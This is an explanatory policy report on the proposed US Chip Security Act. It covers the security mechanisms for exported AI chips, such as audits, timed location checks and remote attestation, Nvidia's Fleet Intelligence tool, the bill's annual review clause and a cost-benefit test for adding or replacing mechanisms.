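# Annual reviews of required security mechanisms in AI chips

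## AI chips, their security mechanisms and the proposed US mandate

An AI chip is a data-centre processor designed to train AI models or run them for users. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many small calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs the best known of them. US export rules cover the chips and the boards and servers that contain them. To ship the more powerful chips to China and some other countries, an exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

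The controls exist largely for military reasons. Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Department of Defense and later founded the analysis firm Decision Tree Research, argues in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that Washington and Beijing both see the chips as the basis of future military superiority. China struggles to make equivalents at home, partly because the United States also restricts the sale of chipmaking equipment, so getting American chips past the controls is profitable.

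Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The allegations have not yet been tested in court. The route is clearer in a second case, for which there are no public figures. According to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg reporters found servers with Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation, in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that the machines had first gone to a customer in Malaysia. Allen estimates that billions of dollars' worth of chips have reached China, some of them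 now held by military research organisations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that the company had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. Allen and Huang could both be right, because export papers record the first buyer but not where the server is a year later.

The Chip Security Act, a bill now close to passage, is meant to fill that gap. It would require exported AI chips to carry, or come under, a chip security mechanism, which is a software, firmware (low-level software stored on a device), hardware or physical measure that protects a chip or shows where it is. The most detailed recent wording is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), by Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and one of the bill's sponsors. It accepts on-site audits, written attestations and timed location checks as mechanisms,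 along with any other measure that the Secretary of Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Those destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary picks. The requirement covers chips and computers for data centres, but not ordinary central processors, network switches or anything that stays in the United States.

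Huizenga's text would require mechanisms that verify whether a chip has been diverted. It would not require diverted chips to stop working, and one clause rules out interpreting it as a requirement for kill switches or geofencing (circuits or code that disable a chip outside a permitted area). The mechanisms therefore produce evidence, usually after a diversion has happened, and an official still has to act on it. The quality of the evidence varies a lot between mechanisms.

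### Audits and written attestations

The oldest method is physical inspection, in which an inspector visits the approved data centre and compares the serial numbers on the racks with the export record. The inspector need not check every chip. If 5% of a large shipment is missing, checking 60 entries drawn at random from the record gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The visit proves that the hardware was in the building that day, but the servers could be moved the next morning. The inspector must also switch on and query a machine to distinguish it from an empty case with the right label. Inspection reveals little about who is using the chips over the internet.

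A written attestation is a company's periodic statement that all its chips are accounted for. Huizenga would accept one only from a company headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of such a company, or another entity that the Secretary finds reliable. The American company must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. This suits a large American cloud company that runs its own buildings abroad. Signing an attestation exposes the firm to penalties if the statement is false, but it does not prove that the chips are accounted for, because a firm can sign in good faith when its inventory is wrong.

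### Location from timed replies

Location verification uses timing, instead of a visit, to check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a signal takes *t* milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back, the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away. A reply after 10 ms, for example, means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. The true distance is normally much shorter, since light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A careful verifier still uses the light-speed limit, because a cheat with a faster link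 or processor could exploit any allowance for these delays.

The operator of a diverted chip can make it look farther from the server than it is by adding delay, but cannot make it look nearer, because the operator cannot remove delay.

How useful this is depends on the data centre's distance from China. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a genuine reply within 12 ms, the chip is at most 1,800 km away, so it is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in the same city as the server can easily meet that limit. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a 1 ms reply to a server there would not rule out China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown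 University, an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That corresponds to a round trip of about 0.2 ms, which requires a server very close to the data centre. Determining whether a chip is in China usually takes far less precision.

A fast reply is evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one shows little about where the chip is, because the network may be congested or the cable may take an indirect route. A missing reply is just as ambiguous, since the chip may be in a warehouse or behind a firewall. Huizenga's text allows for this by letting the Commerce Department require a report when a mechanism still fails to confirm a chip's position after a reasonable time for checks and repairs.

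The other weak point is the key, because the response time only limits how far away the device holding the key can be. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip to Shanghai and leaves a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for it. If the computer has to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, the extra distance lengthens the response time. But if the smuggler has copied the key out of the chip, the computer can sign the numbers itself, and the chip passes the test.

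### Remote attestation, tamper evidence and workload verification

Remote attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from a chip that identifies the chip and the software it runs. It is unrelated to a company's written attestation. Nvidia describes its version in *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization* (2026). A program on the server requests measurements of the GPU's current state. The measurements carry a digital signature backed by certificates that are stored on the device and trace back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with reference values that the company produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

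A pass shows that a genuine chip with approved firmware took part in the exchange, provided that nobody has extracted its key. It does not identify the user or the chip's location, so a genuine, unmodified Blackwell in Shanghai would pass. The check is useful for detecting diversion mostly when combined with timing the response, because the signature identifies the chip and the delay limits how far away it can be.

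Tamper evidence covers seals, coatings, enclosures and sensors that leave a trace when someone opens or alters the hardware. A broken seal on a server is good reason to inspect the chips inside more closely, though a clumsy repair can also break one. An intact seal does not rule out tampering, because a skilled attacker may copy the seal or bypass it. Most seals also need a person to check them, so they share the limits of the audit. Electronic sensors can report automatically, but only while they have power and a connection. Neither seals nor sensors show where a chip is, but tamper evidence can protect the key on which the timed reply and remote attestation both depend.

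Workload verification means checking what a chip computes. For instance, a chip might keep signed records of its work, and a verifier might rerun a sample of the calculations to see whether the records match. This bears on remote rentals, which the other mechanisms miss almost entirely because no hardware moves when, say, a Chinese company rents time on servers in Malaysia. BIS addressed such rentals in a separate rule in November 2026, which requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). In principle, workload verification could support a claim such as "these chips did not train a large model this month". It could not show who ordered the work or what other, undeclared chips were doing, and it is much further from routine use than a timed reply. Huizenga's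 text mentions neither workload verification nor remote attestation, so either would have to be included through the catch-all or as part of a location check.

### What can change after sale

Once a chip is in a foreign data centre, new instructions can still change the procedures that protect it, and updates can change its software and firmware, but its circuits are fixed. Most of the technical mechanisms combine several of these layers, so it helps to consider each layer separately.

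| Mechanism | Open to change after sale | Settled at manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Frequency, sample size, choice of inspector | Nothing of importance |
| Written attestation | Who signs, how often, what the statement covers | Nothing |
| Location verification | Number and position of servers, time limits, software, most firmware | The circuits that store and guard the key |
| Remote attestation | Reference values, checking service, most firmware | The circuits that guard the key, and the first code the chip runs when it starts |
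| Tamper evidence | Outer seals, inspection schedule | Sensors and coatings built into the chip or board |
| Workload verification | Software that records or reruns work | Any circuits that the records rely on |

BIS can replace a corrupt inspector the next month, and an engineer can tighten a loose time limit for replies on the server without changing the chips. A firmware fault is harder to fix because somebody has to install the update, and the operator of a diverted chip has good reason not to. If attackers find a way to read the key out of the circuits, new firmware may make the attack harder, but it cannot change the circuits, so every chip of that design keeps the flaw until its owner scraps it.

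Huizenga's text favors the changeable layers, since it cannot be read as directing the Secretary to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. A location requirement would have to work with the circuits that chips already have. That makes it quicker to introduce but dependent on whatever key protection the designers built in.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

One such system, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, is already in use. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an optional service for data centre operators to monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their GPUs. In an early announcement, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, Nvidia stressed that customers would install the software themselves and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, free of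 charge. A small program on each server, called an agent, reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. The agent can read the machine's configuration but not change it, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code. The service's integrity checks use remote attestation and run daily or on demand.

On 30 November 2026, with Huang about to face Congress, Nvidia announced a second purpose for its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Nvidia, 2026), the company will require neoclouds (specialised cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking shipments in person at customers' sites. Voltgrid News noted that the company gave no start date,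 and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that it disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for refusing.

Nvidia's technical post of May 2026 explains step by step how Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to establish a chip's identity, but not how it establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and communication delay. If so, the 150 km rule applies to it, and a reply is only as trustworthy as its signature. The signature matters for Hopper, the oldest of the three generations the service monitors, because the service offers attestation only on the other two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia does not say why, so it is hard to tell whether Hopper's circuits prevent attestation or an update could add it.

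The scale is also modest. Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs in the field, while Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud business alone. The customer controls the server the agent runs on and can switch the agent off, and Nvidia then has to find out why the chip has stopped reporting. A smuggler's front company may never register as a neocloud. However, the software is easy to improve. Nvidia's release notes for Fleet Intelligence go up to at least version 1.8 and include a fix for a fault that kept some agents from enrolling. Honest buyers also have a motive to install it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs.

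### The bill's path through Congress

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy, so Nvidia can loosen it when attention fades. The Chip Security Act would replace it with a legal duty. Sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Supporters cited a report by the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model.

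A bill with that much support can still fail for lack of floor time, so the sponsors tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Huizenga offered his version as an amendment to the House bill in June 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Banks's office, said that the Senate's leading amendment would include the measure too. By November the Senate's defence bill contained it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), which added that the Trump administration had engaged with lawmakers on the chip measures without endorsing them.

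Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last sign-off on 3 December. The next day, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed to attach the bill to the final defence package and that it had undergone "minimal changes". She also noted that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. As of 4 December 2026, the negotiators had not published the text of the package, and both chambers still had to pass it. Huizenga's amendment therefore indicates what the law may contain, but the published text will override it wherever the two differ.

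## What the Chip Security Act's review clause says

The Chip Security Act's review clause would require the Commerce Department to review the required mechanisms once a year, four times in all. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the defence package containing the bill could come out within days, and described the surviving requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. That description fits the wide range of mechanisms in Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, but it gives no information about the review, which changed a good deal between the bill's first version and the amendment.

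### The Senate bill of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as S. 1705. Within 180 days of enactment, Commerce would have to impose the bill's primary requirement, that every covered chip have location verification before export. Within a year, Commerce would carry out a single assessment, in coordination with the Secretary of Defense, of what else to require. It would have to examine methods including protection against tampering, workload verification, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which comes close to a kill switch. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any mechanism appropriate, the Secretary would have to make it mandatory, as a secondary requirement, within two years of finishing the assessment.

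The annual review is a separate, much narrower provision, section 4(d). Commerce would start the reviews within two years of enactment and repeat them annually for three more years. Each time, it would assess the new mechanisms that companies and researchers had developed in the preceding year, then report to Congress on whether any should be added to the secondary requirements or replace some of those requirements.

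The annual review does not have to cover the primary requirement, location verification. If smugglers learned in 2029 to copy the key out of a popular chip, Commerce would have to report on new mechanisms that might supplement the secondary requirements, but section 4(d) would not require it to report that location verification had failed. The one-year window is also odd, because a good mechanism that Commerce overlooked when it was new would be too old for the next review.

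In the one-off assessment, the Secretary has to identify additional mechanisms "if any", so the list could lawfully be empty, and a new mechanism would then have no secondary requirement to replace. Even if the list is not empty, secondary requirements might not bind exporters until three years after enactment (one for the assessment and two for the rule), while the first annual review is due after two. Commerce could therefore recommend replacing a mechanism that no exporter had yet installed.

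Section 4(d) also requires no action after the report. The duty to adopt mechanisms applies only to the one-off assessment. To act on an annual finding, Commerce would have to use its general powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes most of BIS's work, or wait for Congress to pass another law.

### From the House committee to the defence bill

In the version of Huizenga's companion bill, H.R. 3447, that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, location verification was no longer the primary requirement but one way of meeting it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's wording, which gives Commerce a year to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. Periodic on-site audits also count as such a mechanism.

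Press accounts of the vote disagree about whether the bill requires location verification. Asianet Newsable, relaying a release from the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported that it does. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the bill forces neither location tracking nor remote shut-off on companies and accepts some of their existing security practices. The wording that Rehman quotes supports ZDNet Korea's account. According to the select committee's release, Commerce would also have to study further safeguards, so the rewritten bill evidently kept some kind of follow-up assessment.

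Huizenga's June amendment keeps most of the committee's wording for the primary requirement. However, it replaces the March requirement that exported chips carry a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable" with one that applies only to the extent that it is consistent with the recommendations Commerce sends to Congress 210 days after enactment. A cautious Commerce Department could therefore narrow the requirement in its own report, before writing the rule.

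The House probably never voted on the June wording. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments to the defence bill numbered up to 320, includes only one by Huizenga, on transfers of missile technology to Australia and Britain. The list is good evidence but not conclusive, because it skips number 43. The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and by November the chip measure was in the Senate's version. The "minimal changes" that Eastland's sources described may therefore be changes to the Senate's wording, which may differ from Huizenga's.

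### The June 2026 review

Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce must identify what enhancements, if any, would improve the mechanisms it has already required, which brings the primary requirement into the review. The amendment also sets no one-year window, so Commerce could consider an old idea it had previously passed over. For each method it examines, Commerce must estimate the costs and benefits, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and the cost of defeating the method at scale. A later section discusses these criteria as a test for decisions.

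An enhancement can be a change in procedure as well as a new technology. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could fix or hide problems before the inspectors arrive. Switching to unannounced audits would address this objection and count as an enhancement on any ordinary reading of the word.

Huizenga's amendment also changes the review's purposes. The U.S. Senate bill had Commerce look for mechanisms to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use of chips. The amendment keeps detection as a purpose and adds American technology leadership, orderly implementation and industry feedback. It omits workload verification and changes to the functionality of stolen chips from the list of methods to examine, though a catch-all provision would still let the Secretary study them.

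| | One-off assessment, May 2025 text | Annual review, May 2025 text | Annual review, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First due | Within one year of enactment | Within two years of enactment | Within two years of enactment |
| Number | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Question | What to add to the primary requirement | Whether mechanisms from the past year should join or replace secondary requirements | What would improve the mechanisms already required |
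| Agencies consulted | Defense | Defense | State, Defense, Energy and other relevant agencies, plus the public |
| Adoption | "Shall", if the Secretary finds a mechanism appropriate | No provision beyond a report | "May", if the Secretary finds a mechanism appropriate |

The change from "shall" to "may" gives the Secretary some new discretion, but less than the wording suggests. Both texts require the Secretary to find a mechanism appropriate before requiring it, so under the 2025 version a Secretary who did not want a new requirement could have declined to make that finding. A Secretary could now report to Congress that a mechanism is appropriate and still not require it. On identifying an enhancement, the Secretary must develop incentives for the industry to adopt it, while the equivalent passage in the Senate bill has the Secretary develop requirements.

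The June amendment also removes the word "replace." It refers to enhanced and additional mechanisms but does not require Commerce to consider whether an existing one is still worth keeping. Commerce could probably drop a mechanism anyway by rewriting its own rule, because the primary requirement sets a result and leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the Secretary. But the annual report could be complete without mentioning a mechanism that had stopped working. Industry feedback is the closest thing to a prompt for reconsidering mechanisms, and companies are likely to say more about expensive ones than about cheap, useless ones.

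The review may also lack evidence. The Senate bill requires Commerce to make licence holders report credible information about diversion or tampering. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require reports of failed checks. Commerce may also, but need not, keep a register of exported chips, with their locations and users, and demand the necessary information from designers, distributors and others in the supply chain. An annual review that drew on a register and failure reports would have much more evidence than one that relied on public comments.

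### The calendar

All the deadlines in Huizenga's amendment run from enactment except the last, which runs from the completion of each assessment. If the President signs the bill in mid-December 2026, the latest dates are as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
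| Final rule and primary requirement | One year | December 2027 |
| First annual review | Two years | December 2028 |
| Second and third annual reviews | Three and four years | December 2029 and December 2030 |
| Fourth and last annual review | Five years | December 2031 |
| Last chance to require an enhancement under this clause | Two years after the last assessment | December 2033 |

The clause requires four reviews. The first assessment is due within two years of enactment, and the others follow "annually thereafter for three years". Each assessment and the report on it are due by the same date, so Commerce has to finish the analysis early enough to write it up. If Commerce uses all the time it has for the final rule, it will have less than a year of experience with the primary requirement to draw on for the first review.

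These are upper limits, and Rehman notes that Commerce is free to move much faster. It could publish the final rule in the summer of 2027, review it the following spring, and look at a newly reported attack without waiting for December. Rehman suspects that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the limits after the 2025 version, but presents this as an assumption.

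The meaning of the two-year limit on adoption changed when "shall" became "may". In the Senate bill, the Secretary must act within two years. With "may", the limit reads more naturally as an expiry date, so that two years after an assessment, Commerce can no longer use it as the basis for requiring an enhancement. This does little harm while the reviews continue, because the next one can identify the same enhancement and restart the two-year period, but no review follows the fourth.

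A late assessment would push the final date back, because the two years run from when the assessment is actually completed. In 2034, Commerce could still amend the rule behind the primary requirement, attach conditions to export licences, or write a new rule under its general powers, as it did for the five countries in November 2026. But an exporter could then argue that Congress had created a specific procedure for enhancements and chosen to let it end.

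### Techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment"

In Cotton's bill, the committee text and the June amendment, the primary requirement has to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". How much Commerce could do by amending the original rule depends partly on that phrase. The requirement has no end date and would apply to a chip exported in 2035.

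Read strictly, the phrase limits the requirement to techniques that were feasible on a single day in December 2026, so one that engineers first made workable in 2029 would not qualify. The layout of Huizenga's amendment supports this reading. Enhancements have a separate clause with its own assessment, public consultation and time limit, and Commerce would have little need for this separate process if it could add new techniques to the primary requirement at any time. The phrase would also protect chip designers from a rule that assumed technology they did not yet have.

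On a looser reading, the phrase governs only the first rule. Commerce has a year to write that rule, so it must work with what exists and cannot wait for something better. After that, the test is whether the mechanism "enables reliable verification". The verb is in the present tense and the duty attaches to every export, so if attackers defeat a mechanism in 2029, it no longer passes the test, and the Secretary would be failing in the duty by leaving it in place. The definition of a chip security mechanism has no date in it either, and it includes any other measure that the Secretary finds good enough.

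The strict reading fits the words better, I would expect most lawyers to agree, but it is also less damaging than it first appears.

A technique is broader than a product, so timing a chip's replies, which was feasible in 2026, would remain the same technique with better-placed servers or patched software. Many other techniques were also feasible in 2026. If stolen keys made timed replies worthless, Commerce could fall back on audits, whose feasibility nobody disputes. It could not write a new technique, such as a kind of key storage invented in 2029, into the primary requirement. Commerce would have to use the enhancement clause for that, before the clause expires.

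The freeze would do more harm in the U.S. Senate bill, because the bill's entire primary requirement is location verification, which the annual review does not change.

### Kill switches, geofencing and new hardware

The limits on kill switches, geofencing and hardware changes come from a list of things that Huizenga's amendment may not be construed "to direct the Secretary to" do. One entry covers mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, and names kill switches and geofencing only as examples. It also covers mechanisms that meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

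A future review would have to decide whether the list forbids the measures it names or merely does not require them. The verb "direct" suggests the weaker meaning, because it concerns duties. A drafter who wanted a ban could have written that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch, or that the section does not "authorize" one. So the list means that the primary requirement, which is a duty, does not oblige Commerce to demand kill switches. It has little bearing on the enhancement clause, which only gives the Secretary permission.

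The weaker meaning is the better one, but a chip company could argue for the stronger. Other entries on the same list look like real limits on the section's reach. They exclude chips inside the United States, products not meant for AI data centres, and companies that only manufacture chips which others design. If the drafters meant those entries as limits, the company could argue that they meant the entry on kill switches as one too. Most of those limits also follow from other parts of the text, such as the definition of a covered product, so they do not depend on the list. The company's argument would still give a reluctant Secretary a respectable reason to do nothing.

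Even on the stronger meaning, the entry on hardware covers only location verification. Commerce could consider requiring tamper sensors or circuits that protect a key more securely if it could justify them as something other than location verification. That could be difficult, since the key that signs a remote attestation may also sign a timed reply. Any enhancement would also have to respect a separate instruction to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, and this one is phrased as a duty.

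### The competitiveness waiver

The Senate bill has no waiver. ZDNet Korea reported that the March 2026 committee text included one, and Huizenga's amendment has a detailed version. The amendment lets the Secretary of Commerce waive "any requirements of this section" after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, none of whom can veto the waiver.

The conditions are strict as written. The Secretary must determine that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's other export control powers have not dealt with the underlying problem, which is a sufficient supply of foreign chips free of these requirements. All three conditions must be met, so lost sales alone would not be enough. At least 30 days before acting, the Secretary must send Congress a quantitative analysis supporting the decision,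 which Congress does not have to approve.

The waiver has no expiry date. It also seems broad enough to cover the annual review, because the section itself requires that review. But the waiver's conditions all concern the burden of the mechanisms, and it would be hard to argue that writing a report harms Nvidia's competitiveness.

The waiver comes with a second annual assessment, in which Commerce must compare the competitiveness of foreign and American AI chips. This duty has no end date, unlike the review of mechanisms. From 2032 onwards, Commerce would still have to gather evidence each year for relaxing the requirements, but no longer for strengthening them.

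### Notice, comment and court review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments, and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or unlawful. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control work from these procedures and from such court challenges, so BIS can issue a rule that takes effect the same day. Huizenga's amendment applies section 1762 to the Chip Security Act.

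The amendment restores some of the procedure for the first rule. Commerce must publish a proposed version and seek public feedback on matters such as who must comply, how companies should share information securely, and how the rule would work in countries with data localisation or privacy laws. If Commerce uses the full 270 days for the proposal, it has 95 days left to review the comments and finish the rule.

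Commerce must consult the public during each annual assessment, "in a manner determined appropriate by the Secretary", which might mean a formal comment period or a couple of meetings. After that, it can require enhancements to the security mechanisms without publishing a proposed rule. This is an advantage in an emergency, because Commerce could respond to a new attack with an immediate rule, but exporters might first see the exact wording of a costly requirement on the day it becomes law.

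Without ordinary court review, a chip company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that Commerce had ignored the evidence on cost. Other parties could not use it to force Commerce to produce an overdue assessment or to challenge a decision to leave a broken mechanism in place. Someone might still bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, but those cases are much harder to win. If the December 2028 review is late, it is up to the three congressional committees due to receive it to respond.

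Those committees will see more than the public does. The reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, where details of an unpatched attack could sensibly go. The amendment also applies section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which restricts the release of information that companies give to BIS. An outside researcher could read Commerce's conclusion that a mechanism remains reliable without seeing the failure reports it is based on.

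## Deciding whether to add a mechanism, replace one or wait

Both published versions of the Chip Security Act list what Commerce must examine when it assesses a security mechanism, but neither has a rule, such as weights or a threshold, for turning the findings into a decision. Two Secretaries of Commerce could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same findings and both comply with the law.

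The elements can still serve as a test if Commerce takes them in a sensible order:

1. Does the mechanism work?
2. Can exporters deploy it at scale?
3. What does it cost in money and performance?
4. What new weaknesses does it bring?
5. What would it cost to defeat at scale?

The early questions are the cheapest to answer, and a mechanism that fails one of them needs no further study. For example, if no factory can make a circuit, there is no reason to pay a laboratory to spend six months attacking it. The questions are not in order of importance, though. The cost of defeating a mechanism is the hardest to estimate and often matters most, because it determines which smugglers the mechanism stops.

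### Error rates, scale and cost

A mechanism can fail by missing a diverted chip or by flagging one that hasn't been diverted. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 chips are abroad and smugglers have diverted 100 of them. A check that catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Investigators would have to look into about twelve alarms for each diverted chip they found. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make almost half the alarms true.

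A small demonstration cannot establish a very low false-alarm rate. If testers check 300 chips that have not been diverted and get no false alarms, they can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 chips. Missed diversions are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many a check has overlooked. Testers would have to move some chips, with the owner's consent, and see whether the check detects the move.

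Commerce also has to say what the mechanism is supposed to detect. Luke O'Grady, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy against the original 2025 bills, points out that a chip in a Singapore server could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. A location check could correctly place the chip in Singapore without detecting the shell company.

Deploying a method at scale raises more ordinary problems. A method that works well in a test laboratory must also work behind hundreds of corporate firewalls, and a method that depends on an Nvidia feature may have no equivalent on another designer's chips.

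Lost performance may be the largest cost of a security mechanism. Malaysian trade records value one customer's imports of 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors at about $787 million, according to Bloomberg figures in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). That is about $45,000 each. If a mechanism slows such a chip by 1%, the buyer loses roughly $450 of computing, which is probably more than the mechanism costs. O'Grady expects chip security mechanisms to need extra components, power and processing, and argues that even a slight slowdown adds up across a large fleet. Slowdowns do add up, but their size varies a lot between mechanisms. A location check that stopped the chip completely for one second every hour would reduce its output by about 0.03%, a loss of about $12 on a $45,000 chip.

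The missing threshold matters most when a mechanism is useful but not free. For example, a mechanism that adds $20 to each of a million chips exported a year and prevents 2,000 diversions would cost $10,000 per prevented diversion. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of keeping one chip out of China, which the bill doesn't set. Commerce would have to choose a figure, and if it published that figure, it could hold every later candidate to the same standard. The benefits may also include extra trade, since the U.S. Senate text requires Commerce to recommend in each annual report where export rules could be looser for chips with the required mechanisms.

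### Three possible decisions

Adding a mechanism, replacing one and waiting each require different evidence. Adding a mechanism means that exporters must meet a new requirement as well as the old one. Replacing one means that the new requirement takes the place of the old one. Waiting leaves the requirements unchanged until a later review.

Adding is the cautious choice when the old mechanism still does something useful. But every extra program, circuit or network connection gives attackers another place to try to get in, and the new mechanism brings its own false alarms. The case for adding is strongest when the two mechanisms fail for different reasons. If one misses 20% of diversions, the other misses 30%, and the misses are unrelated, only 6% get past both. But if both depend on the same secret key in the chip, a smuggler who copies the key defeats both, and the second mechanism has added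 cost and very little protection. Commerce therefore needs to know how the two mechanisms fail, as well as how often.

A replacement has to catch what the old mechanism caught, and the surest way to find out is to run both on the same chips for a while. Some of what the old mechanism did may not appear in its official description. For example, an inspector who comes to count servers may notice that the named customer has moved out of the building, which a check that times the chips' replies would miss. A mechanism can still be useful after researchers break it. If the attack takes specialists a year in a laboratory, the mechanism remains useful against a small trader without those resources. Dropping it makes sense if it costs more than the remaining protection is worth, or if the flaw endangers honest users.

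Waiting is reasonable if better evidence is likely to arrive before the next review. A decision to wait should therefore name the missing evidence, who will produce it and by when. Otherwise it is hard to tell apart from a refusal. Waiting also means that another year's chips are exported without the new protection, and this option assumes a later review, which the bill does not require after the last one it schedules.

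Commerce should demand more evidence when a mistake would be harder to undo, so a new circuit needs a stronger case than new software.

### When defeating a mechanism pays

Suppose defeating a mechanism costs $2 million up front for research and equipment, plus $500 per chip, and a diverted chip earns $10,000 more than a legal sale would. These figures are invented. Each chip then contributes $9,500 toward recovering the $2 million, so the smuggler breaks even at 2,000,000 ÷ 9,500, or about 211 chips.

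If *F* is the one-off cost, *c* the cost per chip and *g* the extra earnings per chip, the number of chips needed to break even is *F* ÷ (*g* − *c*), as long as *g* is greater than *c*.

Someone with 50 chips would lose money on this attack and will probably leave the mechanism alone. The research cost would matter little to a large operation. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggled lots range from a handful of GPUs to shipments of 10,000. On 10,000 chips, the hypothetical attack earns $95 million before research costs and $93 million after them. The one-off research cost would have to exceed $95 million to make that shipment unprofitable by itself.

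If the cost of defeating the mechanism rises to $12,000 per chip, the smuggler loses $2,000 on every chip, and a bigger shipment only increases the loss. That stops anyone seeking a profit, but a state that wants the chips for its armed forces may be willing to pay $120 million to defeat the mechanism on 10,000 of them.

Supporters of the bill often say that a mechanism need not be perfect. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that location verification would make circumvention harder, more expensive and more likely to be detected. The example supports this for small smugglers, but large ones can absorb a high one-off cost unless they also face a greater risk of getting caught. A high one-off cost also protects against small smugglers only until somebody sells or publishes the method. A team that has paid for the research could offer to treat other people's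 chips for $2,000 each. A smuggler with 50 chips would then keep $8,000 a chip, and the team would recover its $2 million after about 1,334 chips.

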